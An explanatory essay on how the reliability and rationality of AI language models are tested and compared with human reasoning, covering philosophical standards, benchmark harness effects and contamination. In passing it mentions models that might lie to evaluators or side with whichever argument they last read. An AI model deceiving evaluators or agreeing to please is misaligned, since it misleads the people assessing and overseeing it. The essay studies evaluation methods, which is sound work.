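# How reliably AI systems reason compared with people, and how their rationality is tested

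## What reliability and rationality mean for a learned system

Evaluating how an AI system reasons means finding out how often its conclusions are right, how consistently it reaches them, and how well its judgments and choices follow rules such as those of logic and probability. This is hardest with learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An accountant who distrusts a tax program can ask for its rules and check them, but nobody wrote a list of rules for a learned system. Evaluators therefore mostly give the system problems and compare its answers with a standard, which is the rule or fact that determines whether an answer counts as correct or rational. They often also compare its answers with those of people, who repeatedly make certain mistakes of their own.

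Most current work concerns language models, the learned systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

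The software can always pick the most probable token, but it usually draws one at random according to the probabilities. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls it. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "unclear" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, about 60% of runs produce "yes". At 0.5 the share rises to 78%, and at 2 it falls to 47%. The model is the same in all three cases, and a user who asks once sees only one draw.

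The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result on. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run text through the network, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The pretrained network continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked, to make the kind of response people prefer more likely. However, the response people prefer may not be true. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a rater's approval corrects factual errors only where the rater has checked the claim against something, such as a record or a test result.

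The most advanced models, called reasoning models, go through one more stage of training, which teaches them to write out intermediate steps, or written reasoning, before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the steps as scratch paper to solve multi-step problems that it could not solve in a single pass through the network. The steps do not necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

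A developer who has all of a model's weights can, with enough patience, recompute its output probabilities, but nobody has a general way to translate that arithmetic into steps a person would recognise as reasoning. For example, a sentence that opens "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are", not "is". Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect "plural" in the network's internal activity. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to erase the information and see whether the verb goes wrong, and in experiments that Millière and Buckner report, it does. Establishing this one step in choosing a verb requires a dedicated experiment, and a judgment about a legal case or a drug dose presumably involves a great many steps that nobody has isolated.

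Knowing how a system was trained doesn't settle whether it can reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because its developers trained it to predict tokens. The training objective shaped the system, but determining what the system learned to do requires empirical evidence.

### Two meanings of reliability, and rationality

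Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation mostly lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it, meaning the "tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". This theory, known as process reliabilism, suits opaque machines because the believer need not understand the process, or even be able to give a reason for the belief. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applies it to computer simulations, arguing that researchers may believe a simulation's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time.

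Goldman's definition sets no threshold for reliability, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) assumes that the share of true beliefs must be well above half. Goldman also left open whether "tendency" means the record so far or what the process would do in cases that have not come up. *Beyond transparency* (2025), which applies the theory to algorithms, adopts the second reading. Anyone who buys an AI system should want that reading too, because they need to know how the system will do on next month's questions, and a score of 90% on last month's only records how it has done so far.

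Engineers use the word differently, calling a part reliable if it behaves the same way whenever conditions are the same. *Grounds for trust* gives an example that involves both meanings: a reliable coffee machine that makes good espresso today can normally make good espresso tomorrow. A machine that makes the same burnt espresso every morning is perfectly repeatable but fails at its purpose. Researchers who study language models usually call repeatable behaviour "consistency", which helps distinguish it from correctness.

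Rationality, as distinct from reliability, means meeting standards for belief and choice. Believing that Oslo is both north and south of Berlin violates a standard of logic, while preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates a standard of choice. Which standards should apply to people or to machines is disputed.

A toy test shows how much the three properties can diverge. It has ten pairs of yes-or-no questions, with each pair about the same two cities: is the first north of the second, and is the first south of the second?

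| Invented system | Right answers | Second run | Pairs with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses two questions at random, in different pairs | 18 of 20 | Different misses | 2 of 10 |
| Answers "yes" to everything | 10 of 20 | Identical | 10 of 10 |
| Makes up a fresh map for each run and reads every answer off it | About 10 of 20 | Different answers | None |

The "yes" machine is the most repeatable of the three, but it contradicts itself on every pair. The map-maker does no better than chance, although it never contradicts itself.

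The map-maker is arguably not fully rational, since it ignores evidence, but a standard case in the philosophy of knowledge makes the same point without that flaw. Imagine people whose every perception is faked by an evil demon. They have the same experiences as anyone else and draw the same sensible conclusions, but their perceptual beliefs are false. A language model that reasons impeccably from a forged document is in much the same position, and if the forger changes the document every day, its answers will also vary from day to day. Goldman calls such reasoning conditionally reliable, because it yields truths when its inputs are true. The philosopher Laurence BonJour invented the opposite case, a clairvoyant named Norman whose power is perfectly accurate but who has no evidence that he possesses it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes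 from a reliable process, yet most people still feel that he isn't entitled to hold it.

Some philosophers think language models resemble Norman. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that the models reliably pass on information whose grounds people have already worked out, but don't possess those grounds. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) similarly argues that a machine-learning model can be reliable and still fail to provide knowledge, and compares its outputs with beliefs based on statistics alone. On both arguments, a high share of right answers can still have value, but it can't settle whether a system is rational.

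### Which process has the score?

A reliability figure describes how often a kind of process gives the right answer, such as 80% of the time, so it can't apply to a single answer. Goldman saw that this causes a problem, because people can describe the same process as broadly or narrowly as they like, and the figure changes with the description.

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) developed this into a full objection. Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside. The same process that produced her belief can be described as vision, as judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window, which happens to be transparent). The first is fairly reliable and the last is generally hopeless. Choosing the description that gives the verdict one wanted doesn't solve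 the problem. Conee and Feldman liken it to explaining that races are won by "the suitable type" of horse and then identifying that type by looking at the winner. They judged the prospects for a principled answer "worse than bleak".

The same thing happens with a model's answer about a child's dose of paracetamol. Suppose the model is right on 92% of all questions, 85% of medical questions, and 70% of questions about children's doses, but 96% of those dose questions when the prompt includes the current guideline. These invented figures could all be true at once, and a parent would act differently depending on which one they saw.

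In a reply described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Lyons defends reliabilism by identifying the belief-forming process with the mental algorithms at work and the conditions that affect them, such as the light. Goldman later replied with the example of a basketball player, Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her shots. A friend who watches her can conclude that she has some fairly reliable technique without being able to specify it. That seems right for a casual verdict on Geraldine, but it is less help to someone who has to predict how she will shoot with a different ball. Anyone who relies on a published test score is in roughly that position.

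A case from September 2026 shows how much can depend on the description. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to discover without instructions. Its score compares a model's performance with a human baseline, with credit for needing few actions. To play, a model needs a harness, a program that passes it each new screen, carries out its moves and determines how much of its earlier work it gets back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's model on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

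| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, which is a cleaner comparison. The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but hardly matters on the Provider Adapter, so whether Astra plays better when it reasons for longer depends on the harness.

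OpenAI had argued this point in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support the argument.

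Comparisons between models go wrong when they leave out the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the scores that spread after Astra's launch, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, came from different harnesses. TNW had itself published the two scores together. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a huge jump.

ARC Prize treats Astra's two scores as answers to different questions: how models compare through the same minimal interface, and how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it. That seems right, and it means that "GPT-6 Astra" is too broad a description of what was scored. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness where it could write and execute code, and attributes those results to the model and its tools in combination. The scores from the other two harnesses likewise belong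 to the model in combination with the harness's handling of memory.

Reynolds proposes judging a model together with whatever prompts, records, tools and checkers are active for the task. An evaluator should write down what this combination includes before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the best-performing one afterward. The description also discourages careless extrapolation. If a system answers medical questions well by looking up guidelines, that isn't evidence that it can answer questions that require measuring a patient. Reynolds accepts that the proposal fails if such descriptions don't improve predictions about new cases.

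### Systematic error, noise and the study of hidden processes

A score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose the true answer to a question is 100, and two models each answer it five times. The first gives 108, 112, 110, 109 and 111. The second gives 80, 120, 95, 105 and 100. The first model has a systematic error, or bias, because its answers are all too high, by 10 on average. The second shows no bias in these five answers, but it has a lot of noise, which means that its answers to the same question vary under the same conditions.

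The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures scatter. That is 100 + 2 = 102 for the first model and 0 + 170 = 170 for the second, so someone who can ask only once should prefer the first, biased model. Averaging repeated answers reduces noise but not bias, so someone who can ask five times and take the average should prefer the noisy model, whose average is exactly 100, while the biased model's is still 110.

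Bias is also the more informative of the two, because a steady error in one direction is a clue to the process that causes it. Psychologists have used such errors for half a century to study the human mind, whose workings they couldn't observe directly either. The best-known work is by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases* begins with an example from eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works, but it leads them to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. The direction of these errors is evidence that people are using sharpness as a cue. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge probability and quantity using similar shortcuts, which they called heuristics, and that each shortcut should produce its own pattern of error.

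In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The subjects first said whether the figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10, and 45 when it showed 65. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so a process that used only relevant information would have produced about the same median in both groups. The gap between the medians is therefore evidence that the wheel influenced the estimates, whereas a single estimate of 45 would not be, since a person could arrive at it in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little, an effect they called anchoring.

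Language models can be tested for rationality in almost the same way as people. An experimenter varies a feature that shouldn't affect the answer and sees which way the answers move. In one respect a model is easier to test, because it can be asked the same question a thousand times from a blank start, whereas a person remembers earlier trials. There is disagreement about how far such external tests can justify trust in a hidden process.

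A match with people is harder to interpret. Models learn from human writing, which includes human mistakes and many descriptions of this experiment. If a model's median also moved from 25 to 45, its error would match the human one in direction and size. But if its estimates did not move for less famous quantities, where people's estimates do, the model would more likely have learned the published result, and the evidence that it shares a shortcut with people would be weak.

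## Choosing the standard that answers are judged by

Whether an answer is an error depends on the standard used to judge it, and standards can disagree. Someone who pays 60 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing 5,000 pays more than the 50 they would lose on average without insurance. This is a mistake if only the long-run average matters, but it is sensible if losing 5,000 would ruin them. Evaluators mostly choose among five standards: logic, probability theory, expected utility, accuracy in the real world, and the best use of limited computation.

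### Logic, probability and expected utility

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and a set of beliefs is consistent if they could all be true together. These standards appeal to evaluators because they can apply them without looking up facts. For instance, they can see the contradiction about Oslo and Berlin without checking a map.

Logic is a poor standard for judging uncertain beliefs, though. Suppose an author is 99% sure of each of the 300 statements in her book, and admits in the preface that the book surely contains an error. Her beliefs can't all be true, so she is inconsistent. But if the statements are independent, the probability that all 300 are right is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, so her admission is reasonable.

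Probability theory lets beliefs come in degrees. Its axioms require that every degree of belief is at least 0, that a statement certain to be true has probability 1, and that when two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of "rain" and "no rain" must therefore add up to 1.

Bayes' rule, which follows from the axioms of probability and the definition of conditional probability, determines how much evidence should change a belief. Tversky and Kahneman used the example of a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness identifies the cab as blue, and tests show that this witness gets colours right 80% of the time. Out of 100 such accidents, about 15 would involve blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them blue. The other 85 would involve green cabs,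 and the witness would wrongly call 17 of those blue. Only 12 of the 29 "blue" reports would be right, so the probability that the cab was blue is about 41%, but most people say it is 80%.

The best-known argument that beliefs should obey these axioms uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, and also to degree 0.6 that it won't. They would consider 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, and for another that pays 1.00 if it doesn't. If they buy both for 1.20, they lose 0.20 whatever the weather, because exactly one ticket pays. If they instead believed each to degree 0.4, they would sell both tickets for 0.80 and then owe 1.00, again losing 0.20. People whose prices obey the axioms can still lose bets, but no finite set of bets at those prices is certain to lose.

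The person could refuse to bet, and a language model has no money to lose. The usual reply is that the bets only expose an existing fault. The two tickets together are worth exactly 1.00, but this person values them at 1.20. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the idea to language models, proposing Dutch books both as a definition of understanding and as a training objective.

For choices, the usual standard is expected utility. The chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if they were doing this calculation. One condition rules out circular preferences, such as the earlier ones about tea, coffee and water. Someone with those preferences who will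 pay a penny for each swap to a drink they like better can trade tea for water, water for coffee and coffee for tea. They then have the tea they started with and have spent three pence.

The theory doesn't dictate what anyone should want, so the insurance buyer doesn't violate it. An evaluator usually can't fault a single choice, and has to check whether any one set of values could explain several choices by the same system.

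### Coherent beliefs can be badly wrong

The map-maker in the toy test never contradicted itself and still did no better than chance. Beliefs that come in degrees can also be consistent but inaccurate. In an imaginary city, it rains on 60% of days, and each of four forecasters repeats one forecast every day. A common way to score them is the Brier score, which *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines as the sum of the squared gaps between each belief and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better.

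| Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Score on a wet day | Score on a dry day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.805 | 0.005 | 1.085 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The forecaster with 0.60 and 0.60 scores worse than the one with 0.50 and 0.50 whatever the weather. The philosopher James Joyce proved the general result in 1998. For every set of beliefs that breaks the axioms, another set obeys them and scores better however the world turns out. This gives a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on betting.

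The forecaster with 0.05 and 0.95 is coherent but has by far the worst average. They would also lose more money than the incoherent bettor, who loses 0.20 a day. At their prices they would sell rain tickets for 0.05 each and pay out 1.00 on 60% of days, for an average loss of 0.55 a ticket. No combination of bets at these prices guarantees a loss, so the fault can't be found with a Dutch book, only by comparing the forecasts with the weather.

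Coherence and accuracy therefore need separate tests. A training objective that penalised only sure losses would not correct the 0.05 forecaster. Unlike accuracy tests, however, coherence tests can be used before the answer is known, for example on forecasts of next year's election.

### Accuracy in the real world, and the cost of thinking

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that accuracy in the environment where someone makes judgments matters more than conformity to logic or probability theory. He calls this ecological rationality. *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), by Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer, describes an experiment in which students had to choose the larger of two American cities, San Diego and San Antonio. About two-thirds of the American students got it right, and all of the German students did. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio,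 so they picked the city they recognised. Their ignorance helped because people talk more about big cities.

The shortcut depends on that link between fame and size, so it fails for a small town with a famous murder, for example. This standard therefore requires the evaluator to name the environment. A model's accuracy on exam questions may differ a lot from its accuracy on the questions patients actually type, which is the generality problem again. A shortcut that works for people also may not work for a model. If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data presumably included both city names, so it can't rely on recognizing only one.

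Herbert Simon had made a different complaint in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), that the classical standards ignore the time and effort needed to work out an answer. Nobody can evaluate every possible continuation of a chess game, and a player who tried would run out of time. Simon proposed that people search until they find an option that is good enough. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the general idea into a precise standard in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). Under this standard, the best method is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses.

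Under this standard, a systematic error can be rational. Suppose someone starts from an irrelevant number that is 40 points too high, and each round of thinking halves the remaining error but takes effort worth 3 points of accuracy. The first three rounds gain 20, 10 and 5 points of accuracy. A fourth would gain only 2.5, so the best policy is to stop after three, with an estimate that is still 5 points too high. That error would look like anchoring, the effect in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment.

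An evaluator can excuse any error by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. To prevent this, the evaluator has to use the account to predict something new. If thinking takes less effort, or mistakes have worse consequences, the bias should shrink. This is easier to check with a reasoning model than with a person, since many reasoning models have a setting for how long they reason. If a model's bias stays at 5 points when it can write ten times as many steps without penalty, the effort of further reasoning is not a good excuse for the bias.

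### The dispute over human irrationality

Psychologists compared people with these standards first, and they never agreed on what the results showed. The best-known attack on the conclusion that people are irrational is the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). He argued that the rules of good reasoning ultimately rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions about what follows from what, and that the same intuitions reveal people's underlying competence. So, he concluded, an experiment can't show that this competence is irrational, any more than a survey of native speakers could show that they all have their own grammar wrong. He thought experiments could find only slips in performance, gaps in education, or mistakes by the experimenters.

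Cohen thought the experimenters had the wrong answer to the cab problem. He argued that the share of blue cabs in the city has no bearing on one particular accident unless it reflects a causal tendency, such as blue cabs crashing less often. Without such a tendency, he thought, the two colours start out equally likely and the right answer is 80%. He was partly right, because the calculation that gives 41% assumes that cabs crash in proportion to their numbers, which the problem doesn't state. But it is hard to see why a reader should assume instead that the 15% of cabs that are blue have half the accidents. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by stating in the question that both colours crash at the same rate.

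Cohen's general argument is weaker. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already pointed out in 1980 that many people, on reflection, endorse the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due on a roulette wheel after a run of reds. If considered intuition decided which inferences are correct, this one would be correct, but it is not.

A harder objection to dismiss is that people who make the "error" may be sensibly answering a different question. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, from 1983, people read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But when the two options appear together, people may read "bank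 teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". They may also take "probable", the word used in the problem, to mean something like "plausible".

Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of people still made the error. When they asked which statement people would bet on, 56% made it. So the wording accounts for part of the effect but not most of it. But in 1988, Klaus Fiedler found that the error fell to about one person in five when he asked how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit each description.

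In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West considered four possible explanations: careless slips, limits on computation, the wrong standard, and a different understanding of the task. They found that a mistake on one problem predicted mistakes on others, which shouldn't happen if the errors were just careless slips. They also found that students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were more likely to avoid the Linda error, which counts against the view that the error comes from a cleverer reading of the problem. On some problems about base rates, including the cab problem, the higher scorers did not favour the textbook answer. This suggests that the experimenters' standard is better justified for some problems than for others.

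Ability is only a rough guide to the right standard, however, because students who do well on tests may just be good at guessing what examiners want. This worry is much greater for models, since a larger model may simply have memorised more textbooks. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models questionnaires from several fields and reports that they were highly rational overall, with larger models scoring higher. The benchmark also counts a tendency to cooperate as "collective rationality". By the standard of expected utility, cooperation is rational only for someone who values the result or expects something back, so a single rationality score can mix conflicting standards.

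Rewriting the question helps an evaluator find out whether its wording caused the errors. Suppose a model picks the feminist bank teller in 70 of 100 fresh runs, but in only 20 of 100 once the question states that "bank teller" includes feminist bank tellers. In this invented case the ambiguous wording caused most of the errors, and the remaining 20 need another explanation. Asking the model to restate the question in its own words also helps, although the restatement may not reflect what drove the answer. The evaluator can also show the model the best argument for each answer in separate runs. If the model sides with whichever argument it has just read, its agreement with the textbook is no evidence that it accepts the textbook's standard.

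Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, asks whether some beliefs in conspiracy theories might be appropriate responses to the evidence their holders have. If so, judging a person fairly requires knowing what evidence they had. This is difficult with a language model because nobody knows exactly which documents shaped a given answer.

### Whether a language model can be irrational

Cohen's defence of people doesn't extend to language models, because nobody derived the rules of logic from the models' intuitions. But standards of rationality may not apply to a model at all. Hofweber and colleagues call a toaster that burns the bread arational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. They call a person with contradictory beliefs irrational, because the norms do apply and the person breaks them. They argue that some language models are arational, like the toaster, and that the norms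 do apply to others.

Hofweber and colleagues begin with what makes something a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but other ways of representing the world, such as imagining, are not. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that they are, but would by believing it. Hofweber and colleagues grant that models represent the world, and ask whether any of those representations are supposed to be true.

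That first step is reasonable. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Classifiers could determine from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

According to Hofweber and colleagues, the representations in a pretrained model serve only to help predict text. A false picture of the world would serve that purpose perfectly if it was simpler and predicted the text better, so a pretrained model has no beliefs and is arational. Developers then train the model further, and if this training rewards truthful answers, its internal states can acquire the second function of being true, which allows them to be beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the norm of consistency now applies, and Joyce's proof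 extends this to the probability axioms. Training on text selected for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect.

The obvious weakness, as Hofweber and colleagues admit, is that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and Reynolds's point about unchecked claims applies here too. Another consequence, an odd one, is that two models could give the same answer to every question, yet one would be irrational and the other merely arational because their developers had trained them differently. An evaluator who saw only the answers couldn't tell which was which.

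The probability axioms apply to degrees of belief, and a model's probabilities are for tokens. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap by asking the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any statement. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing ("yes", "sure", "indeed") to get A, and of all the ways of disagreeing to get D. The strength of the model's belief in p is then

A / (A + D)

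which leaves out evasions such as "As an AI, I can't comment". For example, suppose a model asked whether a certain bridge is safe gives agreement 0.72, disagreement 0.08 and other replies 0.20. Its strength of belief is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. Asked whether the bridge is unsafe, it gives agreement 0.24 and disagreement 0.56, for a strength of 0.3. The two add up to 1.2, and at those prices the model would lose 0.20 on a pair of tickets, just like the bettor with the two beliefs about rain.

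The definition is simple and works on any model whose token probabilities are available, but it has trouble separating beliefs from habits of speech. A model that tends to agree would get high scores for both "safe" and "unsafe" without having any view about the bridge. An evaluator can estimate this tendency by asking about invented bridges. The definition is harder to apply to reasoning models, which write many steps before answering "yes" or "no". The practical solution is to run the question many times and count the answers. Hofweber and colleagues also note that the method can't handle a model that lies, since it assumes answers are sincere.

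A model's answers can fail to match its actions even when it isn't lying. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires just when treating it as rational, with those beliefs and desires, predicts its actions well enough. To count as believing that the bridge is safe, the bridge model would have to send the lorry across as well as agree that the bridge is safe. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still open whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. They find the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

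Even if the norms do apply, a model that contradicts itself may not be irrational in the ordinary way. Its training text contains contradictions, so the goal of modeling that text conflicts with the goal of being truthful. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these two goals by training models from scratch on text whose consistency the experimenter controls. In companion experiments of this kind, the models' probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in the text, but when the experimenters updated the models with new facts, the results fell far short of what Bayes' rule requires.

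An older experiment suggests that the separation is harder than it sounds. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models on texts in an artificial language that could only express rankings of 200 objects. The models formed inconsistent beliefs even though each text was consistent. Betz and Richardson suspect that a voting paradox was the cause. Suppose one text ranks A below B below C, another ranks B below C below A, and a third ranks C below A below B. Two of the three put A below B, two put B below C, and two put C below A, so a model that learns the majority view on each pair ends up with a circular ranking. Further training on texts that the models had generated themselves made their beliefs more coherent. We can infer little about current models from such tiny models and a toy language, but the experiment shows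 that a model can learn contradictions from texts that are each consistent.

### The argument that ChatGPT doesn't think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, also start from rationality but reach the more radical conclusion that ChatGPT doesn't think. They argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that if ChatGPT did think, it would not be rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.

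By "rational" they mean that most of a thinker's inferences are correct, meaning that the premises entail or at least support the conclusion. A rational thinker can still make the occasional Linda error. They argue that ChatGPT fails this standard because its evidence consists of statistical patterns among words. It is a fact about English that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is", and concluding from this that Paris is the capital of France would confuse a word with the thing it stands for. On their account, any inference ChatGPT made about the world would contain this mistake.

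Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue against the claim that thinkers must be rational. They point out that a bad inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who finds an invalid step in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Making inferences is thinking, so a model that reasoned irrationally would still be a thinker.

The reply is slightly less decisive than it looks. The teacher recognises the bad step as an inference partly because the rest of the homework makes some sense. Stoljar and Zhang describe something that *never* responds correctly to its evidence, and it is less clear what would justify calling anything it does an inference. The weaker premise is probably the one about evidence, which assumes that a system trained on words can only have information about words. That is close to the redescription fallacy that Millière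 and Buckner warn against. The Othello model, for example, learned from lists of moves and still came to represent the board.

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models, if they think at all, only associate, as a person who once vomited after eating lutefisk feels sick at the smell of it. Learning that the fish was poisoned doesn't cure the nausea, because associations change only through new experiences, not through reasons. The researchers think training changes a model the same way, by repetition and reward.

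Conversation is a difficulty for Gottlieb and colleagues, because models change their answers when people give them reasons. A model shown 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 will pair 4 with 9. They grant that this doesn't look much like association, but reply that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation and that its beliefs, if it has any, are in the weights. On their view, nothing a user types can become a belief or a reason the model acts on. But a patient who can't form new long-term memories can still change their mind while following an argument. If the patient's temporary states can count as beliefs, it isn't obvious why a model's temporary activity couldn't count too.

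An evaluator can often judge a model's answers without deciding whether the model is irrational or arational. A calculator that gives 7 × 8 = 54 is wrong even though it doesn't think. If a model tells one nurse that a dose is safe and another that it isn't, the hospital has a problem either way. The question matters when someone wants to explain the contradiction or predict the next one. It also matters more for some standards than for others, because consistency can be required of answers alone, while expected utility assumes that the system wants something. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adopts the most generous theory he can find and still concludes that models have only a limited range of mental states. If he is right, a model that chooses inconsistently between gambles may have no preferences for its choices to contradict.

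### Several kinds of explanation

Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, think that social scientists have faced this problem before. Anthropologists who study other cultures often meet behaviour that seems irrational, and have to decide whether it is or whether they have misunderstood it. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that came out of debates over this question. They think these approaches also help to determine when a model's behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

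This is attractive because a single model's different mistakes may well need different kinds of explanation. The risk, as with the effort of thinking, is that an evaluator with several explanations available can always find one that fits, so each explanation has to make a prediction.

Suppose a model answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. It may have treated the numbers as software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. If so, the error should disappear when the question is about lengths in metres. The error may instead come from how the software splits numbers into tokens, which has nothing to do with reasons. Then writing 9.90 instead of 9.9 should help, even without mentioning metres. If the error persists after both changes, and the same model correctly subtracts 9.11 from 9.9 in the next line, then it has what it needs to answer correctly but fails to use it, which is much closer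 to what people mean when they call each other irrational.

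## Writing test problems that cannot be answered from memory

Asking whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9 is no longer a good test. People have discussed the question online so often that a newer model may answer correctly only because the answer was in its training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data includes test problems or their answers. Contamination inflates scores by an unknown amount, which makes it hard for evaluators to predict how a system will do on new problems.

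Contamination is hard to prove without access to the training data, but comparing models' scores with people's can suggest it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for the AIME, a mathematics exam for American high-school students. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests the 2025 exam was easier, but models scored lower. One explanation is that the models' training data included the 2024 questions.

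The classic puzzles of psychology are especially weak tests, since textbooks print them along with an explanation of the trap.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, which is half of what remains after subtracting the difference from the total. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

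If the bat costs 1.00, rather than 1.00 more than the ball, then the ball costs 10 cents, and a system that still answers 5 is reciting the original answer. This version isn't enough by itself, because a system that always subtracts the second number from the first would get it right. The table therefore adds a version with new numbers, in which the two cost 2.00 together and the bat costs 0.40 more than the ball.

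| Invented system | Original (5 cents) | New numbers (80 cents) | Bat costs 1.00 (10 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts | 10, wrong | 160, wrong | 10, right |
| Recites the published answer | 5, right | 5, wrong | 5, wrong |
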